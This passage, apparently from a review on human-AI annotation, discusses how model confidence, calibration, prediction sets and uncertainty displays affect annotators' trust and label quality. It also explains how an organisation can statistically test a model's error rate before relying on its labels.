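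Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that every fixed rule of this kind has a similar weakness. A rule C takes the calibrated probabilities p₁, …, pₙ from the members of a team and returns yes or no. Suppose C is never less accurate than the team's least accurate member, in any possible situation. Then there must be one member, k, whose answer it always follows:

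C(p₁, …, pₙ) = yes if pₖ > ½, and no if pₖ < ½

The only exception is when another member gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A calibrated prediction of 100% is always right, so overriding member k is safe. A prediction of 95% isn't enough, because it may be wrong in exactly the cases where the others disagree. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

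The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't mean that following the more confident party usually fails. It also stops applying if the team knows more than the separate probabilities. It helps if the members' errors are independent, or if the team has data on how often each combination of their answers and the right answer occurs. In the example, a record of past disagreements would show that the right answer is always no when the doctor and the model disagree. Using that record would give 140 right answers, or 93%.

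### What gets lost when a person gives only a label

Even with such a record, a combined score may not preserve what the person knows. Nalisnick and colleagues study a doctor whose internal estimates are calibrated within the groups of patients she can tell apart, but who reports only "ill" or "healthy". They assume she gives each answer with the same probability that she assigns to its being true. She would therefore say "ill" for 90% of patients who show the sign and 30% of the others.

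Among the patients whom the model scores at 60%, the best possible combined score is 75% when the doctor says "ill" and 37.5% when she says "healthy". Both are more informative than 60%. But among the patients with a combined score of 75%, those with the sign have a 90% risk and those without it have a 30% risk, and the doctor's one-word answer doesn't show which group a patient belongs to.

Their theorem generalizes this. Let Φ be the group that the person can recognize, and let g be the best combined score based on her label and the model's probabilities. Under the theorem's conditions,

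P(right label | g, Φ) ≠ P(right label | g)

so knowing the group would still change the probability. The conditions are that the person might give the same label in two groups, that the model doesn't separate those groups, and that their true probabilities differ. The combined score must also keep different model outputs distinct.

The result depends on how we assume the doctor answers. If she always said "ill" when she saw the sign and "healthy" when she didn't, her label would reveal the sign, and the combined scores would be 90% and 30%. But with more than two groups, two possible answers could not convey all the information. Asking for her confidence as well as her label is an easy way to recover some of it. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest multicalibrating the model or collecting several human answers for each case.

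A different problem arises when the expert and the model rely on the same evidence. One common method of combining their judgments multiplies the model's probability for each label by how often the expert gives the answer she gave when that label is right, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives "billing" 80%, and an expert who is right 80% of the time on both billing and other letters also says "billing". The method gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. This is correct if their errors are independent. If the expert relied on the same words as the model, the method counts the same evidence twice, and the true figure could still be 80%.

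Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by changing the temperature of image classifiers and combining their scores with human labels. The best-calibrated classifier never gave the best combined result on everyday photographs, where people and the classifier saw the same images. It did on skin lesions when a simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Improving a model's calibration therefore seems to help this kind of combination most when the person has separate information. The skin-lesion result still needs testing with real doctors.

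### Hidden knowledge and delegation

In delegation, whatever assigns the cases has to know where the person is better. For an item x, the best rule sends the item to the person if

P(person is right | x) > the model's highest probability for any label

Call the set of items that meet this condition D. The component that assigns items estimates the person's chance of being right, and its estimates are calibrated within certain groups of items. The central theorem of Nalisnick and colleagues on delegation states that, ignoring ties, this component minimizes errors if and only if

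σ(1_D) ⊆ σ(Φᵣ)

where Φᵣ is its way of grouping items. This notation means that each group must lie entirely inside D or entirely outside it. If one group mixes cases that the person should take with cases that the model should take, the component will treat them alike and get some of them wrong.

Private knowledge can make this standard impossible to meet. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80% of a certain kind of patient. A doctor correctly diagnoses 95% of those she has treated for years and 60% of those she has never met, and the two groups are equally large. Her average is 77.5%, so software that can't tell the groups apart sends every patient to the model. Sending her only the patients she knows would raise overall accuracy from 80% to 87.5%.

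Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining answers suits this situation better than delegating. But the doctor then has to judge every case, so the hospital saves none of her time. An easier solution, where possible, is to record the hidden information. In this example, a note of which patients the doctor already knows would be enough.

### The person's own calibration

All of this assumes that people can judge roughly how likely they are to be right. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested whether improving that judgment helps people use a model. Their participants predicted incomes from census data, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. In a first study with 94 people, a higher ECE in participants' own confidence correlated with both under-reliance on the AI (0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). Skill may explain part of these correlations, because both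 measures count wrong final answers, including those of people who were wrong from the start.

A second study compared three ways of improving people's calibration, without any AI. Some of the 241 participants had to explain why their prediction might be wrong. Others could bet on their predictions, and a third group practiced on 20 cases with feedback about their accuracy and confidence. Explaining and feedback reduced ECE, but betting did not. Explaining was more mentally demanding. People who received no help had the worst calibration, but they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and feedback groups did.

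In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that was 75% accurate and showed calibrated confidence. About half had the feedback session first. This group under-relied on the AI less and gave more accurate final answers than the group without the session. Over-reliance did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did accuracy on cases where the person and the AI had first disagreed. Accuracy on those cases is the more direct test of whether people were choosing better between the two answers.

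Much of the benefit may have come from practice at the task. People who had the feedback session were right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's answer. They were already more accurate than the AI, and seeing its answer did not significantly improve their accuracy. The group without the session had no comparable practice with right answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better calibration from that of better skill.

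The session made people more likely to settle disagreements with the AI by choosing whichever answer had the higher confidence. This reduced errors when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but increased them when it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

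## What annotators do when they see a model's labels and its uncertainty

Annotators who review a model's work usually see its suggested label before forming their own view. People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A suggestion can therefore change an annotator's label even without a confidence score, and any effect of showing uncertainty is in addition to this.

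### Suggestions without uncertainty

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured anchoring with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, workers labeled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Each excerpt could have several of 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labeled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some people saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels, either as a line of text or already highlighted in the form.

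People took longer with suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt) than without them (54 seconds), although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who didn't see them.

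Annotators' labels moved much closer to GPT-4's when they saw its suggestions. A majority of annotators chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions, compared with 81% to 87% with them. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data went from 4 excerpts to 19, so a researcher counting motives would have reached a different conclusion.

Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, although the model's labels were the same both times. The experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the human labels better or worse, because the task is subjective and the annotators often disagreed even without help. But the higher score is not evidence that GPT-4 is good at the task, because it partly measures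 the model's agreement with itself.

The same problem can hide miscalibration. The overconfident model in the earlier example gave 300 letters a score of 97% and labeled 240 of them correctly. If reviewers who see its labels leave 51 of the 60 wrong ones unchanged, 291 of the model's 300 labels will match the reference labels. That is 97%, so the model will look perfectly calibrated. An agency that wants to measure calibration needs reference labels from people who haven't seen the model's labels.

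Experts can anchor on a model's labels too. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, had four policy experts assign topics to each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one transcript alone and on another with GPT-4's labels already highlighted. Their agreement with the model averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect. Agreement was higher with the labels on all four transcripts.

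These experts did work faster, averaging 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without. The averages leave out one expert because of interruptions. That expert was slower with suggestions, at 208 words a minute compared with 251 without them, and including this expert would reduce the average gain from 133% to about 64%. With so few people, the size of the gain is very uncertain, and it's unclear why the crowd workers had no gain.

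Anchoring took a different form in an earlier stage of the same study. Two of the experts drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's list in front of them, and they mostly merged or deleted its topics instead of adding new ones. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including 5 that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. Confidence scores wouldn't have helped with these, because they apply only to labels that the model suggested.

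### Which errors reviewers miss

Both of those tasks lack a firm standard for the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task that has one, finding greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. They showed 2,784 crowd workers a table and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could plant particular errors.

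| Error in the suggested figure | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right figure for a different year or type of emission | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks a rule in the instructions | 31% |

Models can misapply a rule confidently, as they probably did on the empathy task in Ibrahim and Zaki's tests. If reviewers are also worst at catching this kind of error, neither the model's confidence score nor the reviewer offers much protection against it.

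The form required half of the participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the suggested one. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also challenged fewer correct figures. Accuracy was similar, at 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. Making disagreement more work than agreement is still a bad idea for an agency that cares most about missed errors.

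People with a more favorable view of AI missed more errors, so more trust went with worse reviewing in this study. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no clear difference, perhaps because people don't lose trust in the model over errors they don't notice.

These results bear on any workflow that sends people the labels a model is least sure of. *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes one in which a language model labels each item and explains its choice, a trained verifier model scores the label and the explanation, and people redo the labels with the lowest scores. The research lab Megagon Labs, in its post about the work, suggests that the explanations can help annotators understand and trust the model, but the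 items annotators receive are the ones on which the model deserves the least trust.

The model mislabeled 80 of the 200 letters that the agency sends to its expert. She makes only 10 errors on these letters when she works without its labels. If she saw the labels, she would do as well only if she caught at least 70 of the 80 wrong ones and never changed a right one. That is 87.5% of the wrong labels, a higher share than the crowd workers caught even for wrong digits. She would probably catch more than they did, and the labels might help her with letters she finds difficult. Still, the safer default is to hide the model's label on these letters until she has entered her own.

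### Colors that mark uncertain boxes

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that uncertainty information might reduce anchoring by showing people which suggestions to doubt. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 120 crowd workers. Each worker reviewed 15 street scenes in which a model had drawn boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. Workers could move and resize the boxes but not change the type of object.

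Bounding-box annotation needs its own measure of uncertainty, because a model can label a car with high confidence and still draw its box badly. The model in the experiment estimated the uncertainty of each edge. The researchers recalibrated these estimates with isotonic regression, adjusted them for the size of the box and averaged them across the four edges. Half of the participants saw boxes colored by this average, from blue (certain) to red (uncertain), and the other half saw ordinary boxes.

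The usual measure of a box's quality is intersection over union, the area the box shares with the reference box divided by the total area the two cover. It is 100% when the boxes match exactly. The researchers redrew the boxes in all 97 images themselves to get a reliable reference.

| Boxes | Average quality | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's original labels | 84.7% | |
| Model's suggestions | 86.9% | |
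| After review without colors | 88.28% | 26.7 seconds |
| After review with colors | 88.98% | 24.8 seconds |

Colors improved quality by 0.70 points and reduced the time by 7.2%. For a box 100 pixels wide that is misplaced only horizontally, 0.70 points is the difference between being off by 6.2 pixels and by 5.8. This is a small difference, but reviewers without colors improved the model's boxes by only 1.4 points, so the colors increased the benefit of human review by about half.

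The evidence for these overall gains is fairly weak. Both are statistically significant in one-sided tests, but the time saving is not significant in a two-sided test (p = 0.086). Participants also saw different random samples of images, so the initial quality of the model's boxes could vary between them. After adjusting for that quality, the gain in quality shrinks to 0.40 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.136). On the two-thirds of images with the most uncertain boxes, the adjusted gain is 0.55 points and is significant (p = 0.040).

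The colors had a much clearer effect on attention. For each unit increase in the model's uncertainty about a box, on a logarithmic scale, the odds that people adjusted the box fell by 36% in the group without colors and rose by 33% in the group with them. The instructions told people with colors to pay particular attention to uncertain boxes, so some of this shift may come from following instructions, but a workplace could give the same instruction.

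People who saw colors also adjusted the blue, low-uncertainty boxes less often. This saves time if those boxes are accurate, but it leaves errors in place if the model is confidently wrong. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues therefore recommend making reviewers look at some of them. They did not measure trust, but satisfaction with the task was about the same in both groups, so the labels could improve without people noticeably preferring the tool.

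Calibration did not vary in this experiment, since everyone who saw colors saw the same recalibrated estimates. The estimates' discrimination may have helped rather than their calibration, because someone who starts with the reddest boxes in an image uses only the order of the estimates.

### Prediction sets

A color or a percentage tells the annotator that a label is doubtful but not what else it might be. A prediction set does, because it is a list of candidate labels. The method behind it, conformal prediction, ensures that a chosen share of these lists, such as 95%, contain the right label. It needs a model that gives a probability for every label and a sample of items with reference labels that the model didn't see in training. For the complaint letters, it would work like this:

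1. For each letter in the sample, rank the topics from most to least probable and add up their probabilities, stopping at the right topic. If the model gives "billing" 70% and "delivery" 20%, and the letter is about delivery, the total is 90%.
2. Sort the totals and find the value that 95% of them don't exceed, with a small correction for the size of the sample. With 999 letters, this is the 950th smallest total. Suppose it is 97%.
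3. For a new letter, rank the topics and keep a running total of their probabilities. Include every topic for which the running total is 97% or less.

Suppose the model gives a new letter 60% for "billing", 25% for "delivery", 12% for "refunds" and 3% for "gas leak". The running totals are 60%, 85%, 97% and 100%, so the set contains the first three topics. If the model gives a clearer letter 95% for "billing" and 4% for "delivery", the set contains only "billing".

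The guarantee assumes that the new letter comes from the same source as the sample. The total for its correct topic is then equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions among the 999 others. In 950 of those positions, the total is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct topic. This holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets longer.

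The guarantee is an average over all letters, so coverage could be 99% for typed letters and much lower for handwritten ones. It also treats every omission as equally bad. The set in the example leaves out "gas leak" at 3%, although that is above the gas-safety team's 2% threshold.

### Prediction sets in an image-labeling experiment

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested whether prediction sets help people label images. They used a version of conformal prediction that penalizes improbable labels to keep the sets short. Each of 600 people labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. The first group had no help. The second saw the model's most probable label with its confidence score, the third saw its ten most probable labels with scores, and the fourth saw a prediction set without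 scores.

The researchers added heavy blur, snow or frost to 12 of the 16 photographs. The model had not been given such images when they set the threshold, so this was a distribution shift and the guarantee no longer applied. The sets still contained the right label for at least 90% of the distorted photographs in the experiment, but only because they included many more labels.

| Photographs | Average labels in set | Accuracy with one label | Accuracy with ten labels | Accuracy with prediction set |
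|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The advantage of prediction sets seems to have depended more on how hard the photographs were than on whether they were distorted, though the paper's abstract links it to distortion. The sets were worse than a single label on easy photographs, distorted or not, and better on most of the hard ones. People with no help were right on 23.6% of the photographs in the third row and 52.2% of those in the fourth. The sets nearly doubled accuracy in the third row, but a list of 91 labels was no better than no help. A single suggested label made people less accurate in both rows, which looks like anchoring on a wrong answer.

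These differences partly reflect how the researchers sorted the photographs. They called a photograph "easy" if the model had given the right label a high enough probability, so the model's first choice was right on all the easy photographs. It was right on at most 10% of the hard distorted ones. People who saw only that choice were almost certain to do well on the easy photographs and badly on the hard distorted ones. Annotators can't sort their own photographs this way because they would need to know the right answers already. Across all the photographs, people were 41% accurate without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with prediction sets.

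Participants did not seem to notice which display helped them most. To use the same display for another 16 photographs, they offered to pay an average of $1.70 for one label, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for prediction sets. These offers were all well above the roughly $1 or less that the displays had added to average earnings. Zhang and colleagues also cite a smaller experiment in which people with prediction sets reported more trust than people with a single label. It had only 15 people per group, too few to tell whether those with prediction sets also labeled better.

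This experiment comes closer to varying calibration than the one with boxes, since the model's scores were well calibrated on ordinary photographs and much less reliable on distorted ones. But distortion also made the model less accurate and the photographs harder for people to recognize. The groups also differed in several ways, including that people given one or ten labels saw scores while those given prediction sets didn't. Zhang and colleagues leave to future work the natural comparison between prediction sets and a list of labels with recalibrated scores.

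### Physicians who trusted the model more

Two studies asked professionals how much they trusted a model while they checked its output. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased areas on 30 spinal scans. Each physician saw half the scans with a heatmap of the model's uncertainty and half without.

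| Measure | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the outline (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

A heatmap doesn't alter the outline underneath it, so the higher quality ratings probably reflect a change in the physicians' opinions rather than in the outlines. The researchers recorded ratings and time but not corrected outlines, so the study can't show that the heatmap led to better labels. It also can't show that trust was better placed, because the reported averages combine scans with good and poor outlines. A third of the scans had been chosen because the model's outline was poor, and physicians should ideally trust those outlines less and the good ones more.

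The heatmap gave useful information about the model's errors. The share of wrongly marked pixels was 2.1% in the third of test scans with the lowest uncertainty and 18.4% in the third with the highest. The heatmap also marked the faulty area in four of the five scans in the experiment where the model had failed badly. These results don't show whether the physicians acted on the warnings, which matters because they were also spending less time on each scan.

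Duan and colleagues tested only one version of the uncertainty estimates, with a reported ECE of 0.092. The experiment therefore tested the effect of showing a moderately calibrated heatmap, not the effect of calibrating it. Trust rose by 0.9 points among residents and by 0.4 among the most senior physicians, but with three people at each level, this only weakly suggests that less experienced reviewers respond more.

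### Pharmacists who trusted the model more but followed it less

The pharmacist study is more informative because it recorded both trust and decisions. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference pictures and accepted or rejected each bottle. They checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI's advice, which was right on 82 of them. Half of the pharmacists got the advice with a histogram of 50 probabilities, which the researchers produced by running the model 50 times with random parts switched off. A tight green cluster meant the model was confident, and a wide spread of colors meant it wasn't.

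In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) told pharmacists the right answer after each bottle and then asked them to rate their trust from 0 to 100. Trust at the end was higher with the histogram, but the result is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). A two-sided test would give about 0.07. Average trust over the whole session was 77 with the histogram and 70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

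The histogram had a clearer effect on how trust changed from one bottle to the next. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, trust fell more among pharmacists who could see that it had been confident, which seems reasonable. But their trust also fell when the AI correctly rejected a bottle, while trust rose among pharmacists without the histogram. The histogram had a wide spread in 16 of the 22 correct rejections. Pharmacists apparently trusted the AI less when it showed uncertainty, even though its advice was right and the uncertainty was useful information.

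*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pharmacists' decisions. The last two rows of the table combine the paper's results for different kinds of bottle.

| Outcome | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| Wrong drugs accepted, per 100 bottles | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
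| Right drugs rejected, per 100 bottles | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

Pharmacists who saw the histogram rated their trust in the AI higher, if anything, than those who saw only its advice, but they made slightly fewer correct decisions. They also followed the AI less often when it correctly approved a bottle, accepting 94.1% of these approvals compared with 99.2% in the advice-only group.

Accuracy is the wrong measure if accepting a wrong drug is much worse than rejecting a right one. The histogram prevented about one acceptance of a wrong drug for every two extra rejections of a right one, a trade most pharmacists would gladly make. However, the researchers had put the wrong drug in 24 of every 100 bottles. If the true rate were 1.5%, the dispensing error rate that Lester and colleagues cite, and people made each kind of error at the same rate as in the study, there would be more than 40 extra rejections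 for each wrong drug caught. That may still be worthwhile.

Lester and colleagues also conclude that the histogram helped pharmacists resist bad advice to accept a wrong drug. Pharmacists resisted such advice 83.3% of the time with the histogram and 76.7% without it. But each group had 15 pharmacists, who each saw only two bottles with such advice, so the percentages represent 25 and 23 decisions out of 30. A difference of two decisions is far too small to support the conclusion.

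The pharmacists who saw the histogram decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those with advice alone, depending on the kind of bottle. Yet *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports, from eye tracking in the same experiment, that showing uncertainty made people look at the original photographs for longer. The two findings are hard to reconcile. If the eye tracking is right, the histogram led people to check the bottle more carefully, which would fit with the extra rejections.

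### Why the effect of calibration is still unknown

None of these studies compared well-calibrated with badly calibrated uncertainty while keeping everything else the same. Comparing an uncertainty display with no display can't separate the effect of calibration from that of discrimination. So there is almost no direct evidence about whether calibrating a model's scores changes annotators' trust in it or the quality of their labels. The nearest evidence is Li and colleagues' experiment on recognizing cities, which resembles image labeling but varied only the average level of confidence.

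The studies also provide little support for treating trust as a sign of better labels. Only the pharmacist study measured both. Its gain in trust was uncertain, and the kind of errors people made changed without the total falling. Labels improved in the experiment with boxes, but it did not measure trust. The physician study found that trust rose but did not measure the resulting labels.

Researchers can spoil a model's calibration by the way they choose items for an experiment. Suppose a model is right on 95 of the 100 items to which it assigns 95% confidence. If researchers want plenty of errors to study, they might use all 5 wrong items and only 20 of the right ones. The model is then right on 80% of the 95%-confidence items that participants see, so it is overconfident in the experiment even though it was calibrated on the original 100. The pill-recognition model normally identifies 98.5%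 of pills correctly, but the researchers reduced this to 79% by including more of its errors, so participants did not experience whatever calibration its histograms originally had.

Choosing items by their uncertainty avoids most of this problem. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues chose equal numbers of images with low, medium and high average uncertainty, without looking at which boxes were wrong. This changes how many uncertain boxes people see, but it should leave the error rate at each level of uncertainty roughly unchanged.

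A direct test with the complaint letters would be fairly simple. Two groups of annotators would review the same letters with the same suggested labels. One group would see confidence scores of 95%, 80% and 60%, and the other would see 99%, 97% and 90%. The order of the letters would be the same in both groups, so only calibration would differ. Annotators would decide for themselves which letters to read closely, because calibration would matter much less under a fixed quota. The researchers would record trust, how often annotators kept right and wrong suggestions, and how many final labels matched those of experts who had never seen the model's labels.

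## Testing calibration before a workflow relies on it

An agency doesn't need to wait for that experiment to find out whether a model's scores are good enough for its own letters. "The model must be well calibrated" is too vague a requirement to pass or fail. "Fewer than 5% of the labels we accept unchecked are wrong" is specific enough, and the agency can test it like this:

1. Name the decision and its costs. If the agency routes letters by confidence and an error is as bad as 20 checks, accepting labels unchecked pays only if fewer than 5% of them are wrong, so 5% is the pass mark.
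2. Choose the measure. With one threshold and equally costly errors, this is the error rate among accepted labels. A team that acts on a 2% chance of a gas leak needs class-wise calibration instead.
3. Draw a random sample of the letters that the model will actually label, and have people label them without seeing the model's answers.
4. Count the errors above the threshold, both overall and in any group that might differ, such as handwritten letters.
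5. Approve the threshold only if the upper confidence limit on the error rate is below the pass mark, which the agency should write down before it sees any results.
6. Repeat the test when the model, the instructions or the letters change.

A perfectly calibrated model can fail this test. In the complaint example, such a model is wrong on exactly 5% of the letters it scores at 95%, so accepting those letters would leave no margin.

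If a manager also uses the scores to predict how many errors remain, the agency can check that prediction with the same sample. In a random sample of 200 of the 800 accepted letters, the calibrated scores predict about 21 errors and the overconfident ones about 4. An expert who finds 20 errors has good reason to reject the overconfident scores.

### How many labels to check

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items need human review. But there is a standard way to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. If the accepted letters are a random sample, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves this and uses it to calculate an exact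 limit, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound.

The simplest case is a sample with no errors. If 5% of accepted labels were wrong, the chance of drawing n correct labels in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 labels and 4.8% for 59, so the agency needs 59 accepted labels, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. It would need 299 to show that the rate is below 1%. Only accepted labels count, so if the threshold accepts half of the letters, a random sample of all letters must be about twice as large.

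With a sample this small, the agency will reject many good models. The table shows how many errors the agency can allow in larger samples, and how often a model would pass.

| Accepted labels checked | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong | Chance of passing if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 17% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% | 32% |
| 311 | 9 | over 99% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 38 | over 99% | 94% |

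Eight errors in 300 would pass, but nine would narrowly fail. Nine errors give an estimated error rate of 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 5.6%. The one-sided upper limit, which is the fairer comparison with the table, is still about 5.2%.

Published results often look firmer than they are because the samples are small. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests of Jev, labels accepted at a confidence of at least 0.9 met the 85% accuracy target on six tasks. The whole 95% interval lies above 85% on only three of them (dialect, figurative language and misinformation). Accuracy on politeness was 89.7%, but this is based on about 97 accepted labels, and the interval starts at 83.5%. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend a small labeled validation set for each new concept, and their intervals suggest that a few hundred accepted labels is more realistic than a few dozen.

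The agency can't increase its sample size by running the model five times on the same 59 letters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlation between repeated judgments of one item in every setting it examined, so five answers about one letter are far from independent.

Errors in the reference labels can also make a good model fail. If the expert mislabels 5% of letters, even a perfect model will seem wrong 5% of the time and will almost never pass. A second expert should therefore review the disagreements without knowing which label came from the model.

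### Several thresholds and several groups

Testing many thresholds and keeping one that passes raises the risk of a false pass. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of thresholds tested. With 20 thresholds, an error-free sample must then contain 117 accepted labels instead of 59. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, divides the risk this way across every combination of scoring method, threshold and sample size it tries.

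Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids the correction. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) does this for language models that judge other models' answers. The agency would start with the strictest threshold, move to a looser one after each pass and stop at the first failure. But an early failure ends the search even if a looser threshold would have passed. This can happen because accepting more items sometimes lowers the error rate, as *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) points out. If a model's most confident labels include a cluster of errors, starting with the strictest threshold can end the search at the first test.

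The agency could also choose a single threshold on one sample and test it on another. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) proposes thresholds on one sample and certifies them on another, with a separate limit calculated for each predicted class. If no threshold passes for a class, every case in that class goes to a reference model. In the agency's case, letters labeled "billing" might go through automatically while an expert reads every letter labeled "gas leak".

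Labels can pass an overall check even if one group of them would fail. Suppose the agency checks 311 accepted letters and finds nine wrong labels, six of them on the 30 handwritten letters. The overall result passes, although a fifth of the handwritten letters are labeled wrongly. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% for each type of letter, the agency needs at least 59 error-free labels from typed letters and 59 from handwritten ones. If it wants 95% confidence that both claims are true, it needs at least 72 from each. A random sample will contain few letters from a rare group, so the agency should sample extra letters from that group and give them less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

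Testing every group separately soon requires too many labels. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) describes checking a model's labels on a sample of historical English texts from about 85 combinations of decade and genre. Showing that the error rate is below 5% in each combination would take over 5,000 labels, all of them correct. The paper instead recommends checking enough labels to estimate overall accuracy to within one percentage point, which is about 1,475 if accuracy is 96% and the collection is very large. It then advises checking whether the errors are random or concentrated in particular constructions or parts of the collection. This seems a sensible compromise, with separate tests only for groups where errors would be most harmful.

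### When annotators disagree

These calculations assume that each letter has one correct label. Suppose a customer writes that she never got her money back for a parcel that didn't arrive. Of 100 annotators, 60 choose "billing" and 40 choose "delivery". Testers usually treat the majority label, "billing", as correct.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that calibration error is meaningless when annotators disagree. If 60% of annotators label a letter "billing", a model that predicted the annotators perfectly would give that label 60%. Over many letters with the same split, its top choice would always match the majority, so its accuracy would be 100% at a confidence of 60%. Its standard calibration error would be 0.40, and the model could reduce it only by raising its confidence above the share of annotators who chose the label.

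They propose comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of human labels on each item. Their main measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

distance = ½ Σ |model's probability for a label − share of annotators who chose it|

For a model that gives "billing" 80% and "delivery" 20%, this is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. On letters with a 60/40 split, the two measures rank models in opposite orders.

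| Model's probabilities (billing / delivery) | ECE against the majority label | Distance from the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0.40 |

Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on about 1,500 pairs of sentences, for which 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. An imaginary model that knew the exact distribution of human answers had an ECE of 0.25, while a real classifier had a better ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling reduced the classifier's ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the human answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The effect would be smaller on ordinary data, because the dataset's creators had picked sentence pairs on which earlier annotators were split.

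Measuring the distance between a model's confidence and the annotators' split accurately requires many annotators per item. If the true split is 60/40, five annotators usually won't reproduce it, and even a model that gives exactly 60% will be 0.17 away from their observed split on average. With 100 annotators, this falls to about 0.04.

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, offers a version that needs fewer labels per item because it averages over groups. It keeps the formula for ECE but replaces the accuracy in each bin with the average share of annotators who chose the label:

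SMECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average share_b − confidence_b|

The model that gives 60% to the 60/40 letters scores zero. Leznik overstates the case by presenting this as proof that ECE is the wrong measure whenever labels are probabilities. The problem comes from converting a 60% share into a definite "billing". If the agency instead used one randomly chosen annotator's label for each letter, the model would be right 60% of the time, and its ordinary ECE would approach zero in a large sample.

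*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that the share of annotators who choose an answer is not the probability that the answer is right. If annotators are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority of 101 annotators is right about 98% of the time. A model that reported 60% confidence in the majority answer would then be far too cautious. This objection applies to questions with a definite answer, such as whether a letter reports a gas leak, where disagreement is probably error. It may not apply to whether a request is polite, since that may have no answer beyond what people think of it.

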